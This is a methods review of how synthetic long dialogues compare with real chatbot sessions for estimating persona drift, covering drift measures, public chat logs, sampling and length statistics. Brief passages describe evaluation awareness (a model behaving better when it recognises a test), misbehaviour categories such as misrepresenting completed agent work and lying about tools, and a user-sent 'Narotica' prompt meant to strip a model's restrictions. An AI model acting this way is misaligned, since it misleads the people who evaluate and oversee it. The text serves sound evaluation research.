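# How realistic synthetic long dialogues are compared with real deployment sessions

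## Synthetic test dialogues, real sessions and the drift estimate

Developers train chatbots built on large language models to have the character of a helpful, even-tempered assistant, and a business or a user can assign another role through a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The character may slip over a long conversation. *Persona drift* is a move away from the model's default or assigned character or manner during a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses the term for a gradual move away from the personality that the provider specified; other researchers also apply it to assigned roles. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model playing a Socratic tutor, which asks questions and holds back the answers. The role has teaching value only if the model maintains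 it for the whole session.

Measuring drift takes many long conversations, so researchers often have a second language model play the user instead of recruiting people. How well the resulting estimates apply to real users depends on how closely these synthetic conversations resemble *deployment sessions*, the conversations people have with a model in ordinary use.

### How a synthetic dialogue comes about

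A *synthetic dialogue* is a test conversation in which a language model writes the user's messages. The *simulated user* is that model together with its instructions. The *target model* is the assistant whose behaviour the researcher measures. A *turn* is one user message and the reply to it.

The researcher starts with a scenario and a description of who the user is, what they want and perhaps how they write. Some researchers invent these. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, instead had a language model read recorded conversations and extract each user's goal. The simulated user receives the goal and the conversation so far and writes the next message, then the target model replies. This repeats until the simulated user signals that it has finished or the dialogue reaches a maximum length. Meridian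 Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes much the same cycle for Petri, an open-source testing tool from the AI developer Anthropic, except that the model playing the user can also invent the results of the target's tool calls. A judge model then scores the transcript.

Designs within this pattern vary a good deal. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight turns. Luz de Araujo and colleagues fixed the user's messages in advance, some taken from real users and others written by a model, and ran each dialogue past 100 turns. That is longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot sessions.

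Real people end a conversation when they have their answer, lose interest or run out of time, so session lengths vary. A stopping rule that gives every synthetic dialogue the same length removes that variation. Where drift builds up over a conversation, as it did in the experiments of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the drift estimate depends partly on the length chosen.

### How researchers measure drift

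Some researchers ask the target model a fixed *probe question* at set points and compare the answers. Li and colleagues replaced the user's message at each turn with the probe and scored the reply with a small program. For example, if the system prompt required French, the program returned the probability that the reply was in French. *SPASM* (2026) poses the probe before the dialogue begins and again later, and measures drift as the cosine distance between the two answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

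*Judge scores* are another model's ratings of the replies. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four judge models fill in an 18-item clinical questionnaire after every four messages of a conversation. They studied drift in a simulated student with ADHD, so their results concern a model in the role of a person, not an assistant. A third approach, used by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) in *The Assistant Axis*, tracks how far the target model's *internal activations*, the numbers it computes while writing, move from the pattern typical of its default character.

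The measures can disagree. Leins and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model can keep answering direct questions in character while the persona fades from its unprompted behaviour in the conversation. A probe would then show stability, while a judge reading the ordinary replies would see drift. Averaging any one measure over many dialogues gives a *drift estimate*, a figure for how often, how far or how soon persona drift occurs.

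### An average over the wrong distribution

Write *P* for the distribution of deployment sessions, meaning all the sessions that real users would have with the target model, each with its probability. Write *Q* for the distribution from which the test dialogues come. If *d*(*x*) is the drift in dialogue *x*, a test with *n* dialogues yields

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x_i), \qquad x_i \sim Q .$$

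The drift estimate approximates the average of *d* over the synthetic dialogues, *Q*, but readers usually take it for the average over real sessions, *P*. Adding more synthetic dialogues makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the average over *P*.

The gap between the two averages has two sources, which become visible once the dialogues are sorted into kinds, such as coding help or talk about a personal crisis. Let *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ be the shares of kind *k* in deployment and in the test set, and let *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ be the average drift in real and in synthetic dialogues of that kind. Then

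$$E_Q[d] - E_P[d] = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\,a_k \;+\; \sum_k q_k\,(b_k - a_k) .$$

The first sum is the error from having the wrong mix of dialogue types in the test set. The second is the error from user behaviour, since a simulated user may push the target model differently from a real one even within the same type of dialogue.

Suppose, using invented figures, that emotional conversations make up 5% of deployment and half of the test set, and that drift occurs in 30% of real emotional sessions and 2% of other real sessions. The true drift rate in deployment is then 3.4%. The test set's mix alone would raise the estimate to 16%. If simulated users are also more insistent than real ones, so that 40% of the synthetic emotional dialogues drift, the estimate rises to 21%.

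There is some experimental evidence for both errors. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models lost an assigned persona faster when users brought tasks than when users interviewed the persona about itself, so the mix of dialogues affects the average. On behaviour, Li and colleagues found that the target model gradually adopted the instructions they had given to the *simulated user*. To rule out the simulated user's system prompt as the cause of the drift, they reran the test without it, but the simulated user was still a chatbot. Luz de Araujo and colleagues object to such designs in general because, when two models talk, the data cannot separate the effect of a long conversation from the effect of having a model as the conversation partner.

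Nobody observes *P* directly. Researchers have *reference logs*, a set of recorded deployment sessions, which may be old, filtered, or drawn from the users of a different model. For an unreleased model, no sample from *P* exists.

### Three meanings of "realistic"

People who call test dialogues realistic may mean any of three things. *Indistinguishability* means that a judge, human or machine, cannot tell a synthetic dialogue from a real one. *Representativeness* means that kinds of dialogue and user behaviour occur in the same proportions in the test set as in deployment. *Predictive validity* means that results measured on synthetic dialogues match those in deployment.

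The literature is inconsistent about how to judge a simulated user. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) considers a simulated user valid if it behaves as real users have been observed to behave in similar contexts, which is close to representativeness. For the book *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), the ultimate test is whether the simulator predicts how a system performs with real users.

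A set of 100 synthetic dialogues about personal crises could be indistinguishable from real crisis sessions and still be useless for estimating the overall drift rate in deployment, because deployment covers many other topics. A set of 100 real crisis sessions would have the same problem. Conversely, a test set can match deployment in its mix of topics and in how users behave, yet still be recognizable as synthetic because of a minor formatting detail that has no bearing on drift.

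Mehri and colleagues borrow a distinction from the evaluation of generative models to describe two ways a simulator can be unrepresentative. It can have low precision, which means it produces behaviour that real users rarely show, or low recall, which means it leaves out behaviour that they do show. Low recall is perhaps the worse problem for measuring drift, because the missing users might be the ones whose sessions go wrong, and the transcripts contain no sign that they are missing.

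*SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested programs that imitate people clicking on search results, and found almost no relation between how easily a classifier could tell simulated sessions from real ones and how well the simulated clicks ranked ten search systems (r = 0.09 across 48 simulator runs). Rankings were judged against the order given by trusted relevance judgments. On one set of 1,257 real sessions, the simulator that was easiest to detect (0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) ranked the systems almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A crude simulator that considered only a result's position on the page was slightly harder to detect, at 0.75, but its ranking was no better than chance. Other comparisons with real behaviour were more closely related to ranking quality, including how far down the page users clicked (r = −0.43, so a larger mismatch went with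 worse rankings). The study used clicks rather than conversations, and the search systems were artificial, but its results are reason not to assume that a synthetic dialogue that a judge mistakes for a real one will also give an accurate drift estimate.

A direct test of predictive validity needs results from deployment, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report one from OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took recorded ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user message, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the newer model's release, they counted again in real traffic. Over 60 pairs of misbehaviour and release, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but one behaviour was 21 times as common as predicted. Their method keeps the real user's words and regenerates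 a single reply, so it is no evidence that simulated users predict drift over many turns. They also found that errors from different sources can partly cancel, so a single close match may be partly luck.

Predictive validity also depends on whether the researcher wants an absolute drift rate or a difference between models. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six language models answer 60 survey questions as residents of 12 countries and compared the answers with real surveys. Of the variance in the errors, 58% was common to all six models, and about two thirds of that common part was the same in every country. Error that is the same in every country cancels when one country's result is subtracted from another's. Similarly, a simulated user who provokes too much drift in every target model would inflate the absolute rate but might not change the difference between two models. In the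 survey study, however, the average error fell only from 0.199 for single countries to 0.166 for differences between countries. Among the differences for which the data were conclusive, 64% still missed the true value by more than ten percentage points.

### Why simulate, and when to be unrepresentative on purpose

Simulation is cheap and quick. Anthropic presents Petri as a way to test many ideas about a new model with minutes of hands-on work each. Leins and colleagues note that some people, such as students with a particular severity of symptoms, are hard to recruit in sufficient numbers. Privacy is another reason to use simulation. Real sessions contain things that users told a machine in confidence, and developers keep most logs to themselves, so an outside researcher may have no real sessions of the right kind. Researchers can also run the same simulated user against every target model,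 and can test a model before it has any real users.

A random sample of conversations can easily miss rare situations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations has less than a one-in-ten chance of containing it, so a researcher who wants to see how the model behaves in that situation has to construct it.

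A test built for this purpose is a *stress test*. It concentrates on the conditions that cause a failure, to show whether the failure can happen and what it looks like. A *frequency estimate* measures how often the failure happens in use, so those conditions have to occur at their natural rate. Anthropic runs evaluations devoted to conversations about suicide and self-harm, and adding unrelated conversations, such as recipe requests, would not improve them. Leins and colleagues left out the personas known to drift very little, which makes sense when comparing remedies for drift, but it means that their average drift is not a rate for simulated students in general.

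Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says that its scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many scenarios could bring out a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. The tool screens the simulated user's messages for realism but leaves in whatever the test requires, such as giving the target model unusual authority. The test doesn't require implausible user behaviour, which may lead the target to recognise that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*). The target may then behave better than it would in deployment. A stress test therefore needs believable users, even though it doesn't need a representative mix of topics.

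Stress tests are poor forecasting tools. Williams and colleagues compared their own method with a set of prompts that OpenAI had collected because earlier models failed on them. For types of prohibited content whose real rate changed by at least half between releases, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, which is close to chance, while ordinary conversations predicted it 92% of the time.

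### The order of the checks

The first step in interpreting a drift estimate as a frequency is to choose reference logs, because any faults in them affect every later comparison. The next step is to compare the synthetic dialogues with those logs on length, topic shifts, emotional content and the share of role-play. This requires little more than labels on both sets, and a large mismatch explains part of the gap between *Q* and *P*. Behaviour is best compared after that, on matched tasks, because users who want different things will write differently anyway.

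*Discriminators*, classifiers or judge models used to tell synthetic dialogues from real ones, can then detect differences that nobody thought to list. Human judges help establish whether a person would notice those differences. Neither result shows whether the differences affect drift, so the researcher next varies how realistic the dialogues are and checks whether the measured drift changes. The researcher corrects the drift estimate last, because the correction uses the composition figures and can fix only the errors that the earlier checks have found.

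## Choosing the real sessions to compare against

Reference logs stand in for *P*, the sessions that real users would have with the target model. Before choosing logs, the researcher should write down which product, users and period *P* covers. A drift estimate for a companion app needs different logs from one for a coding assistant. Researchers outside the large AI companies have to use public logs, and much of their work relies on two collections from 2023 and 2024.

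### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered the public free use of two chatbots in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4, and both were on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where programmers host demonstrations of AI models. Users needed no account but had to agree twice to the publication of their chats. From April 2023 to May 2024, the team collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 IP addresses, and 76% of the conversations were with GPT-3.5. The largest groups of users were in the United States (22%), Russia (16%) and China (10%).

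Zhao and colleagues think most of these users had links to the IT community because of where the chatbots were hosted. They also suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that required registration. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations with 25 models, collected from April to August 2023 on the Chatbot Arena website, where visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side. Vicuna-13B, a version of the site's default model, answered almost half of them, and GPT-4 fewer than 1%. Most users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions and finds that adversarial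 and explicit requests tend to come early. A simulated user who becomes hostile only gradually would therefore look unusual compared with these conversations, even if such users are common elsewhere.

Any drift in either collection is the drift of older models, from 2023 and early 2024. The users' messages also depend on those models, because from the second turn on, users are reacting to what the model wrote. Someone who gave up after three poor answers from Vicuna might have continued for 20 turns with a current model.

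Several kinds of use are also missing. Neither site required an account, so there are no sessions in which a model uses stored memories of the user. There are practically no *agent sessions*, in which a model does a long task with tools such as a browser or a code editor. People who did not want strangers to read their chats stayed away or left things out, and their conversations are probably among the most personal.

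Companion apps, in which people befriend or romance a chatbot character, are another gap, and the available substitutes are small. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, and kept 145 after removing very short transcripts and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity. Donors chose what to share, and the discarded role-play might have been the most relevant part for a study of persona drift. The remaining Replika transcripts average 564 turns, and WildChat has very few conversations that long.

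### Newer public logs

More recent logs are available, each with its own bias. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) describes two that continue the older collections. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects conversations that users made public through a link. *@GrokSet* (2026) covers public exchanges with the chatbot Grok on the social network X.

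| Log | Latest data | Size | Where the conversations come from | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-4.8M | July 2025 | 3.2 million conversations | The WildChat service, with newer OpenAI models | Much automated traffic; no toxic conversations |
| Arena Human Preference 140K | July 2025 | 135,634 votes | Visitors comparing two anonymous models | Users are testing models; a record may be part of a longer session |
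| ShareChat | October 2025 | 142,808 conversations | Share links from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude | Users publish the conversations they want others to see |
| @GrokSet | October 2025 | 182,707 threads | Posts on X that involve Grok | Users write for an audience, often with several people in the thread |

WildChat-4.8M is the closest to a successor. The "4.8M" in its name is the number of conversations before a toxicity filter removed about a third of them. The removed conversations may include heated sessions in which a model stopped acting in character. ShareChat covers five products very unevenly. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts 94,086 conversations with ChatGPT and only 911 with Claude in a release of 129,584. None of the four logs is a random sample of private sessions with a commercial assistant.

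### How large the selection bias is

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, measured WildChat's bias by comparing WildChat-4.8M with non-public logs of the 2024 conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They grouped the Copilot users by the number of days on which they used it, and measured the differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. WildChat was closer to the most active Copilot users (0.26 for the purposes of conversations, 0.19 for their subjects) than to the least active (0.34 and 0.28), so it overrepresents experienced users. Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, because it belongs to a search engine and about half or more of its users' tasks were quick factual lookups.

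Suh and Chang trained a classifier to identify which log a conversation came from, using only the user's messages, without the placeholders that replace names in some logs. It distinguished WildChat from LMSYS-Chat-1M with 78.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They then selected subsets of the two logs with the same mix of tasks, topics and follow-up requests and similar lengths, and accuracy fell only to 74.9%. A simulated user can therefore match one log on every labelled category and still differ noticeably from the users in another.

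It is better to use at least two reference logs, partly because the distance between them helps in judging how far the synthetic dialogues are from real ones. Suh and Chang compared the mix of tasks in LMSYS-Chat-1M with that in ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between category shares, was 13 percentage points. Random halves of the same log differed by about 1.3 points. A synthetic set 10 points away from LMSYS-Chat-1M would be closer to it than ShareGPT is. However, agreement between two public logs doesn't show that both are representative of real use, since they may lack the same users.

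The reference logs should also be different from the logs used to train the simulated user. Suh and Chang trained seven simulated users, each on a different log, and each predicted user messages from its own log better than the other six did. The choice of training log also affected the target model's results. One assistant solved 9.6% of a set of mathematics problems with a simulated user trained on WildChat, and 26.8% with one trained on ShareChat.

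### What counts as one session

A session can be defined as a *thread*, a single conversation in which the model receives the earlier messages each time it replies, or by an *idle-gap rule*, which starts a new session whenever the user has been silent for a set time, such as 30 minutes. If someone writes six messages on Monday and four more in the same thread on Friday, that is one session of ten turns under the first definition and two sessions, of six and four turns, under the second.

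For persona drift, the thread is usually the better unit, because Monday's messages can still affect Friday's replies. Splitting at idle gaps is more useful for studying the user, for example whether people become more irritable during one sitting. If the product has a memory feature, earlier threads can also influence the model, so the researcher may need to follow each user across threads.

Whoever compiled a log has often already made part of this choice by deciding which requests belong to the same session. Zhao and colleagues received WildChat as separate requests and joined them into threads by matching the text, the IP address and technical details of the browser. Researchers can use the scrambled IP addresses in the release to follow users roughly across threads. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) points out that LMSYS-Chat-1M is less suitable for following users because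 it has little information beyond the text.

Some logs break up long sessions. A widely used copy of ShareGPT divides long conversations into pieces short enough for a model to process at once, so its longest sessions appear as several shorter ones. Each record in the Arena log is a vote, and a user can vote several times in one conversation, so Suh and Chang kept only the longest record from each session.

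### Removing copies and automated traffic

Public chatbot logs include conversations sent by scripts as well as by people. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation in WildChat-4.8M as templated if at least 100 conversations shared its first 500 characters. By this rule, 39% of the log was templated. The most common template, with about 200,000 conversations, is an instruction to play a chatty character in a gaming group. To avoid most of this traffic, they excluded everything from September 2024 onwards, which removed almost a year of the newest data.

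They also removed IP addresses that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages, or that had more than 161 conversations. The filter excluded about 0.2% of addresses but a fifth of all conversations. In the older logs, Suh and Chang removed exact copies, common opening templates and texts that also appeared in another log. This reduced the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M by 46% and that of WildChat by 40%.

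If the researcher leaves such traffic in, it can look like a popular interest. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing both collections, shows prompts for the image generator Midjourney as a distinctive topic of WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson found that a single Midjourney template accounts for 4.6% of WildChat-4.8M.

Removing every repeated prompt is risky in a study of persona drift, because people copy prompts too. Zhao and colleagues found that 211 users had sent one prompt a total of 3,903 times. The prompt tells the model to become "Narotica", a character without restrictions. A template filter would delete these sessions, even though they show real people trying to change the model's character. A safer rule is to look at how many users sent the prompt and how quickly, and to keep at least one session per user. The researcher should also report drift with and without the doubtful sessions.

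Filters that suit another study may be wrong for this one. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) left out WildChat conversations with adversarial or explicit labels before sampling. To compare real and simulated users on the same tasks, *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) selected about 1,000 English conversations in which the user spent at least four turns on a single task. It left out WildChat's toxic part and sometimes cut turns on other subjects. This selection allows a fair comparison of behaviour within a task, but it can't show how often users change the subject or become abusive.

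### Sampling sessions or turns

Suppose, with invented figures, that a log contains 100 sessions, of which 90 have 2 turns, 9 have 8 turns and 1 has 50. Together they have 180 + 72 + 50 = 302 turns. The longest session is 1% of the sessions but has 50 of the 302 turns, about 17%. If the researcher draws turns at random, the chance that a turn comes from session *i*, which has *L*ᵢ turns, is

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{L_i}{\sum_j L_j}.$$

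The average session in this log has 3 turns, but the average turn belongs to a session of about 11 turns. If drift begins at turn 21 of the longest session and occurs nowhere else, 1% of sessions contain drift, but 30 of the 302 replies, about 10%, are out of character. Researchers should sample sessions to estimate how many conversations go wrong and turns to estimate how many replies are out of character, and they should use the same unit for the synthetic dialogues.

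A simple random sample of sessions will contain few long ones. In WildChat, 3.7% of conversations have more than 10 turns, so a sample of 1,000 would include about 37 of them. A better method is to divide the log by length, draw extra sessions from the long groups, and record each group's true share so that the researcher can restore the proportions later. Sampling individual turns instead of whole sessions also yields more material from long sessions, but turns from the same session resemble each other, so 1,000 turns from 20 sessions are much weaker evidence than 1,000 turns that each come from a different session. Multiple sessions from one heavy user cause a similar problem, which the researcher can reduce by limiting the number of sessions per user.

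### OpenAI's test of WildChat against current traffic

Given these distortions, WildChat might not be useful for predicting how a current model behaves. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested this at OpenAI. They took a random sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations and used the method of Williams and colleagues to regenerate the last reply in each with five newer models (o3 and four from the GPT-5 series, up to GPT-5.4 Thinking). A judge model checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, including encouraging emotional reliance and lying about tools. They compared the resulting rates with those in each model's own production traffic, estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

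Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. The average error was a factor of 3.6, so a predicted rate of 1% could mean an actual rate of 0.3% or 3.6%. These errors were 1.86 times as large as OpenAI's when it starts from its own recent conversations. This is a good result for contexts that were two to three years old, but the predictions are still imprecise.

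The old WildChat conversations also revealed at least one failure specific to a newer model. GPT-5.1 Thinking habitually called a search tool as if it were a calculator, about as often on WildChat as in deployment. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models on each kind of misbehaviour by both WildChat rate and production rate. The average rank correlation was 0.57, so the WildChat ranking was only a moderately reliable guide to the production ranking.

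Predictions were worst for six kinds of misbehaviour related to agent work, such as misrepresenting what the model had completed. The average error for these was about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. A few extreme misses probably account for much of this average, since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11. Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's private reasoning, so the researchers repeated the grading without it. The average error rose only to a factor of 4.0, but predictions of how often models conceal their uncertainty became about three times worse.

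Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking check the responses for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from synthetic dialogues in Petri, the testing tool in which a model plays the user. The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also appears in Petri's high-stakes scenarios. But the researchers note that common faults such as made-up facts may largely determine both scores, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about rarer failures.

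The study only indirectly supports using WildChat to compare persona drift. None of its 19 categories is drift itself, although one covers the model claiming to have had real-world experiences. The earlier replies came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and about two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so the study couldn't show how a current model's character changes over a long conversation of its own.

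No one outside OpenAI can check the main result. WildChat is public, but only OpenAI has the production conversations, and it published only overall rates and statistics. Other researchers can't examine how the company sampled its traffic or add a category for persona drift. Both sets of rates also reflect OpenAI's full safety system, so someone who accesses the same model another way may measure different rates even on WildChat.

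### What developers' aggregate figures can replace

Privacy is a legitimate reason for keeping such logs closed, since removing names doesn't always hide who is writing. Even inside Microsoft, Hicke and Tomlinson received the data only after automatic filters had removed personal details, and they reported only averages over more than 200 users. They could not release the Copilot logs, so they repeated the analysis on WildChat to give others results they could check.

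Aggregate figures are often enough to estimate the mix of sessions. If a developer publishes the shares of different topics and lengths, an outside researcher can use them as the *p*ₖ in the formula for the error of a drift estimate, as long as the test set uses the same categories. The researcher can also use them to check how much a public log differs from current use.

They can't replace transcripts in any comparison that requires reading what users wrote, such as a discriminator test or a human judgment of realism. They also make the researcher rely on the developer's definitions of a session and of each category. Separate totals may not show how many sessions are both emotional and long, the combination that matters most for drift. If 3% of sessions are emotional and 4% are longer than 10 turns, anywhere from zero to 3% could be both.

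An outside researcher should ask the developer for a table that counts sessions by each combination of length, subject and role-play. It should come with the dates covered, what was excluded and the rule for what counts as one session. A developer could also run the researcher's own classifier on its private logs and return only the counts. Sheahan and Carroll recommend that companies test public collections of conversations shared with consent against their private data, as OpenAI did with WildChat.

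## Comparing length, topic shifts, emotional content and role-play share

After choosing reference logs, a researcher can label them and the test set with the same program, then compare the composition of the two. Length is a sensible first comparison because longer sessions have more room for topic shifts, emotional messages and role-play.

### Length

The number of turns is the number of chances the user has to push the model in some direction. The number of words or *tokens* (the word pieces that models process) measures how much text separates the system prompt from the current reply. Researchers need both counts because a simulated user can match real users on one and be far off on the other.

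Liu and colleagues compared real and simulated users on the same tasks. The real users averaged 7.01 turns and 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2, playing a persona written for each task, also averaged 7.01 turns but wrote 2,102 words. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, averaged 7.43 turns and only 90 words. The selection left out short conversations, so the 7.01 turns are not an estimate of ordinary session length.

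The number of turns in a ChatGPT session depends on which branches are counted. ChatGPT stores each conversation as a tree, and a new branch starts whenever a user edits an earlier message or requests a new reply. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) followed the branch marked as current in the export, or the deepest branch if none was marked. Counting every branch would overstate session length, but keeping only one hides how often people asked the model to try again, which most simulated users never do.

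Averages are a poor way to compare lengths. Suppose five real sessions have 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 turns, and five synthetic dialogues have 4 turns each. Both sets average 4 turns. Liu and colleagues use the *Wasserstein distance*, which for two sets of *n* sessions can be found by sorting both by length, pairing them in order and averaging the differences:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x_{(i)} - y_{(i)}\right| .$$

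In this example *W* is (3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 9)/5 = 3.6 turns, almost the length of the average session. The distance is useful for ranking several simulators, but medians and upper percentiles are easier to interpret. Here the median synthetic dialogue is too long (4 turns, against 2 in real sessions) and the longest is much too short (4 turns against 13).

Most real sessions are very short. Yan and colleagues give a median of one turn for both WildChat-4.8M and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with means of 1.6 and 2.0. Conversations in their own ShareChat dataset have a median of two turns and a mean of 4.6, and a few run to hundreds of turns. Upper percentiles are harder to find, but only 3.7% of conversations in the original WildChat went beyond 10 turns, so its 95th percentile was 10 or lower.

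*Signals, Evidence, and Context* gives higher figures for the same sources. Its median is 3 for ShareChat's ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok conversations, 1 for Perplexity and 2 for WildChat. Its mean for Gemini is 11.2, compared with 4.9 in Yan and colleagues' count. The study counted pairs of assistant and user responses in a subset of each log. If a pair requires the user to write again after a reply, one-question conversations have no pairs and are left out of the statistics, which could explain much of the difference. A researcher who compares synthetic dialogues with a published median has to use the same unit and exclusions.

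Message length has an even heavier tail. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a study of what people think while they talk to a model, the median user message was 13 tokens and the typical reply about 560. User messages stayed about the same length throughout a conversation, while replies shrank slightly, to around 480 tokens by turn 20. Yan and colleagues report a *mean* user message of 1,993 tokens for WildChat-4.8M and 70 for LMSYS-Chat-1M. Pasted documents and the templated traffic that Hicke and Tomlinson found probably account for much of the WildChat mean, so a simulated user who wrote messages of that length would resemble very few real users.

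Test designs replace this variation with a fixed or maximum number of turns. Li and colleagues used eight turns, Lu and colleagues allowed up to 15, and Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, used exactly 100. In a fixed-length test, every dialogue runs to the set number of turns, whereas only 3.7% of WildChat conversations have at least 11 turns. Reani and colleagues treat turns 1 to 33 as the early phase of a dialogue, but at least 96% of WildChat conversations end before turn 33.

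The people who reach turn 11 are also unusual, because most users have left by then. The researcher should therefore compare late turns in synthetic dialogues with late turns in long real sessions, not with real sessions in general.

When a simulator caps dialogue length, its typical dialogue can still be too long while its longest ones are too short. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, compared 4,000 real customer-service chats at Nubank, a digital bank, with 1,000 simulated ones. The median real customer wrote 3 messages and the median simulated customer wrote 6. But the 95th percentile of the real chats was 10 customer messages, while no simulated chat had more than 8. About a quarter of the simulated chats reached 8 messages, compared with 10.6% of the real ones. A cluster at the maximum like this usually indicates a cap. The simulated customers also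 wrote more words. The customer wrote at most 50 words in total in 89% of real chats, but in only 22% of simulated ones.

The amount of text also matters. At the typical message lengths in *ThoughtTrace*, 100 turns come to about 57,000 tokens. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, uses 985 conversations selected from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 98% of its test items came from conversations of 10,000 tokens or fewer. Those conversations are neither a random sample nor recent, but the gap is large. A long test also doesn't guarantee a long context. Reani and colleagues used a sliding window, which normally drops the oldest messages as new ones arrive, so their target models may not have had the beginning of the dialogue when they wrote the last replies. Drift estimates should include both the number of turns and the largest number of tokens the target model received at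 once.

### Topic shifts, returns and pauses

A program can find where a user changes the subject by turning each message into an embedding and measuring the cosine similarity between neighbouring messages. It marks a boundary wherever the similarity falls below a threshold. The researcher sets the threshold by trying several values on sessions that people have divided by hand.

This method can mistake a short follow-up for a topic shift. Someone who asks for a poem about autumn and then writes "make it shorter" has not changed the subject, but the two messages have little in common as text. The median user message is 13 tokens, so this will happen often. Embedding each message together with the reply, or comparing blocks of several turns, reduces these errors. Simulated users tend to write full sentences that repeat the subject, so a method that works well on synthetic dialogues may find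 too many topic shifts in real ones.

Alternatively, a judge model can identify topic shifts using written definitions. *Def-DTS* (2025), a method for dividing everyday conversation into topics, has the model classify what each utterance does. Comments, answers and moves to a sub-topic count as the same topic, while introducing a related but different topic or changing the subject completely counts as a shift. In one of its examples, someone says that pets are cute and the other person mentions that huskies are hard to look after, which is only a sub-topic. Sub-topics can be hard to distinguish from related topics. If a user planning a trip to Lisbon asks how to conjugate Portuguese verbs, two careful readers could disagree about whether the topic has shifted. The researcher should settle such cases with examples in the instructions, then check a sample of real and synthetic dialogues by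 hand.

Studies of real logs give only partial evidence on how often users change topic. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) started with 60,949 coding conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that conversations often mixed several tasks, some unrelated to coding. A model split them into single-topic pieces, and two annotators who checked 383 of its decisions judged 92% to be correct. The study kept 66,371 coding pieces, 71% of which had only one turn, and discarded the rest, so these figures don't measure how many topics a session had.

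*How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to split the chats of engineers running a large demonstration network into single-topic segments. Of these segments, 95% had fewer than 10 exchanges. In the longest, which had 42, a junior engineer configured a network switch and asked about each command. People who use a chatbot for company, rather than for specialist work, may stay on a topic for much longer.

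Yan and colleagues counted the distinct *intentions* in each conversation, a measure related to topic shifts. The median was two for ChatGPT and Claude and one for Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Human annotators accepted 96% of the intentions that a model extracted. An intention can be narrower than a topic, since asking for a cover letter and then for interview advice is two intentions within one subject. None of these figures measures how often topics change per session in a general log, so a researcher will usually have to measure that rate on the reference logs.

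Test dialogues are much more uniform. Lu and colleagues gave each simulated user one conversation topic. Reani and colleagues had a model plan each 100-turn script and then write the user's messages so that the speaker, scenario, facts and goals stayed the same. Their user stays in one scenario more than twice as long as any of the network engineers stayed on one topic. Dialogues are also uniform in tests that do not measure drift. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests assistants that use online tools. Its simulated user makes an initial request and two follow-ups, and is instructed to extend the existing conversation with each follow-up.

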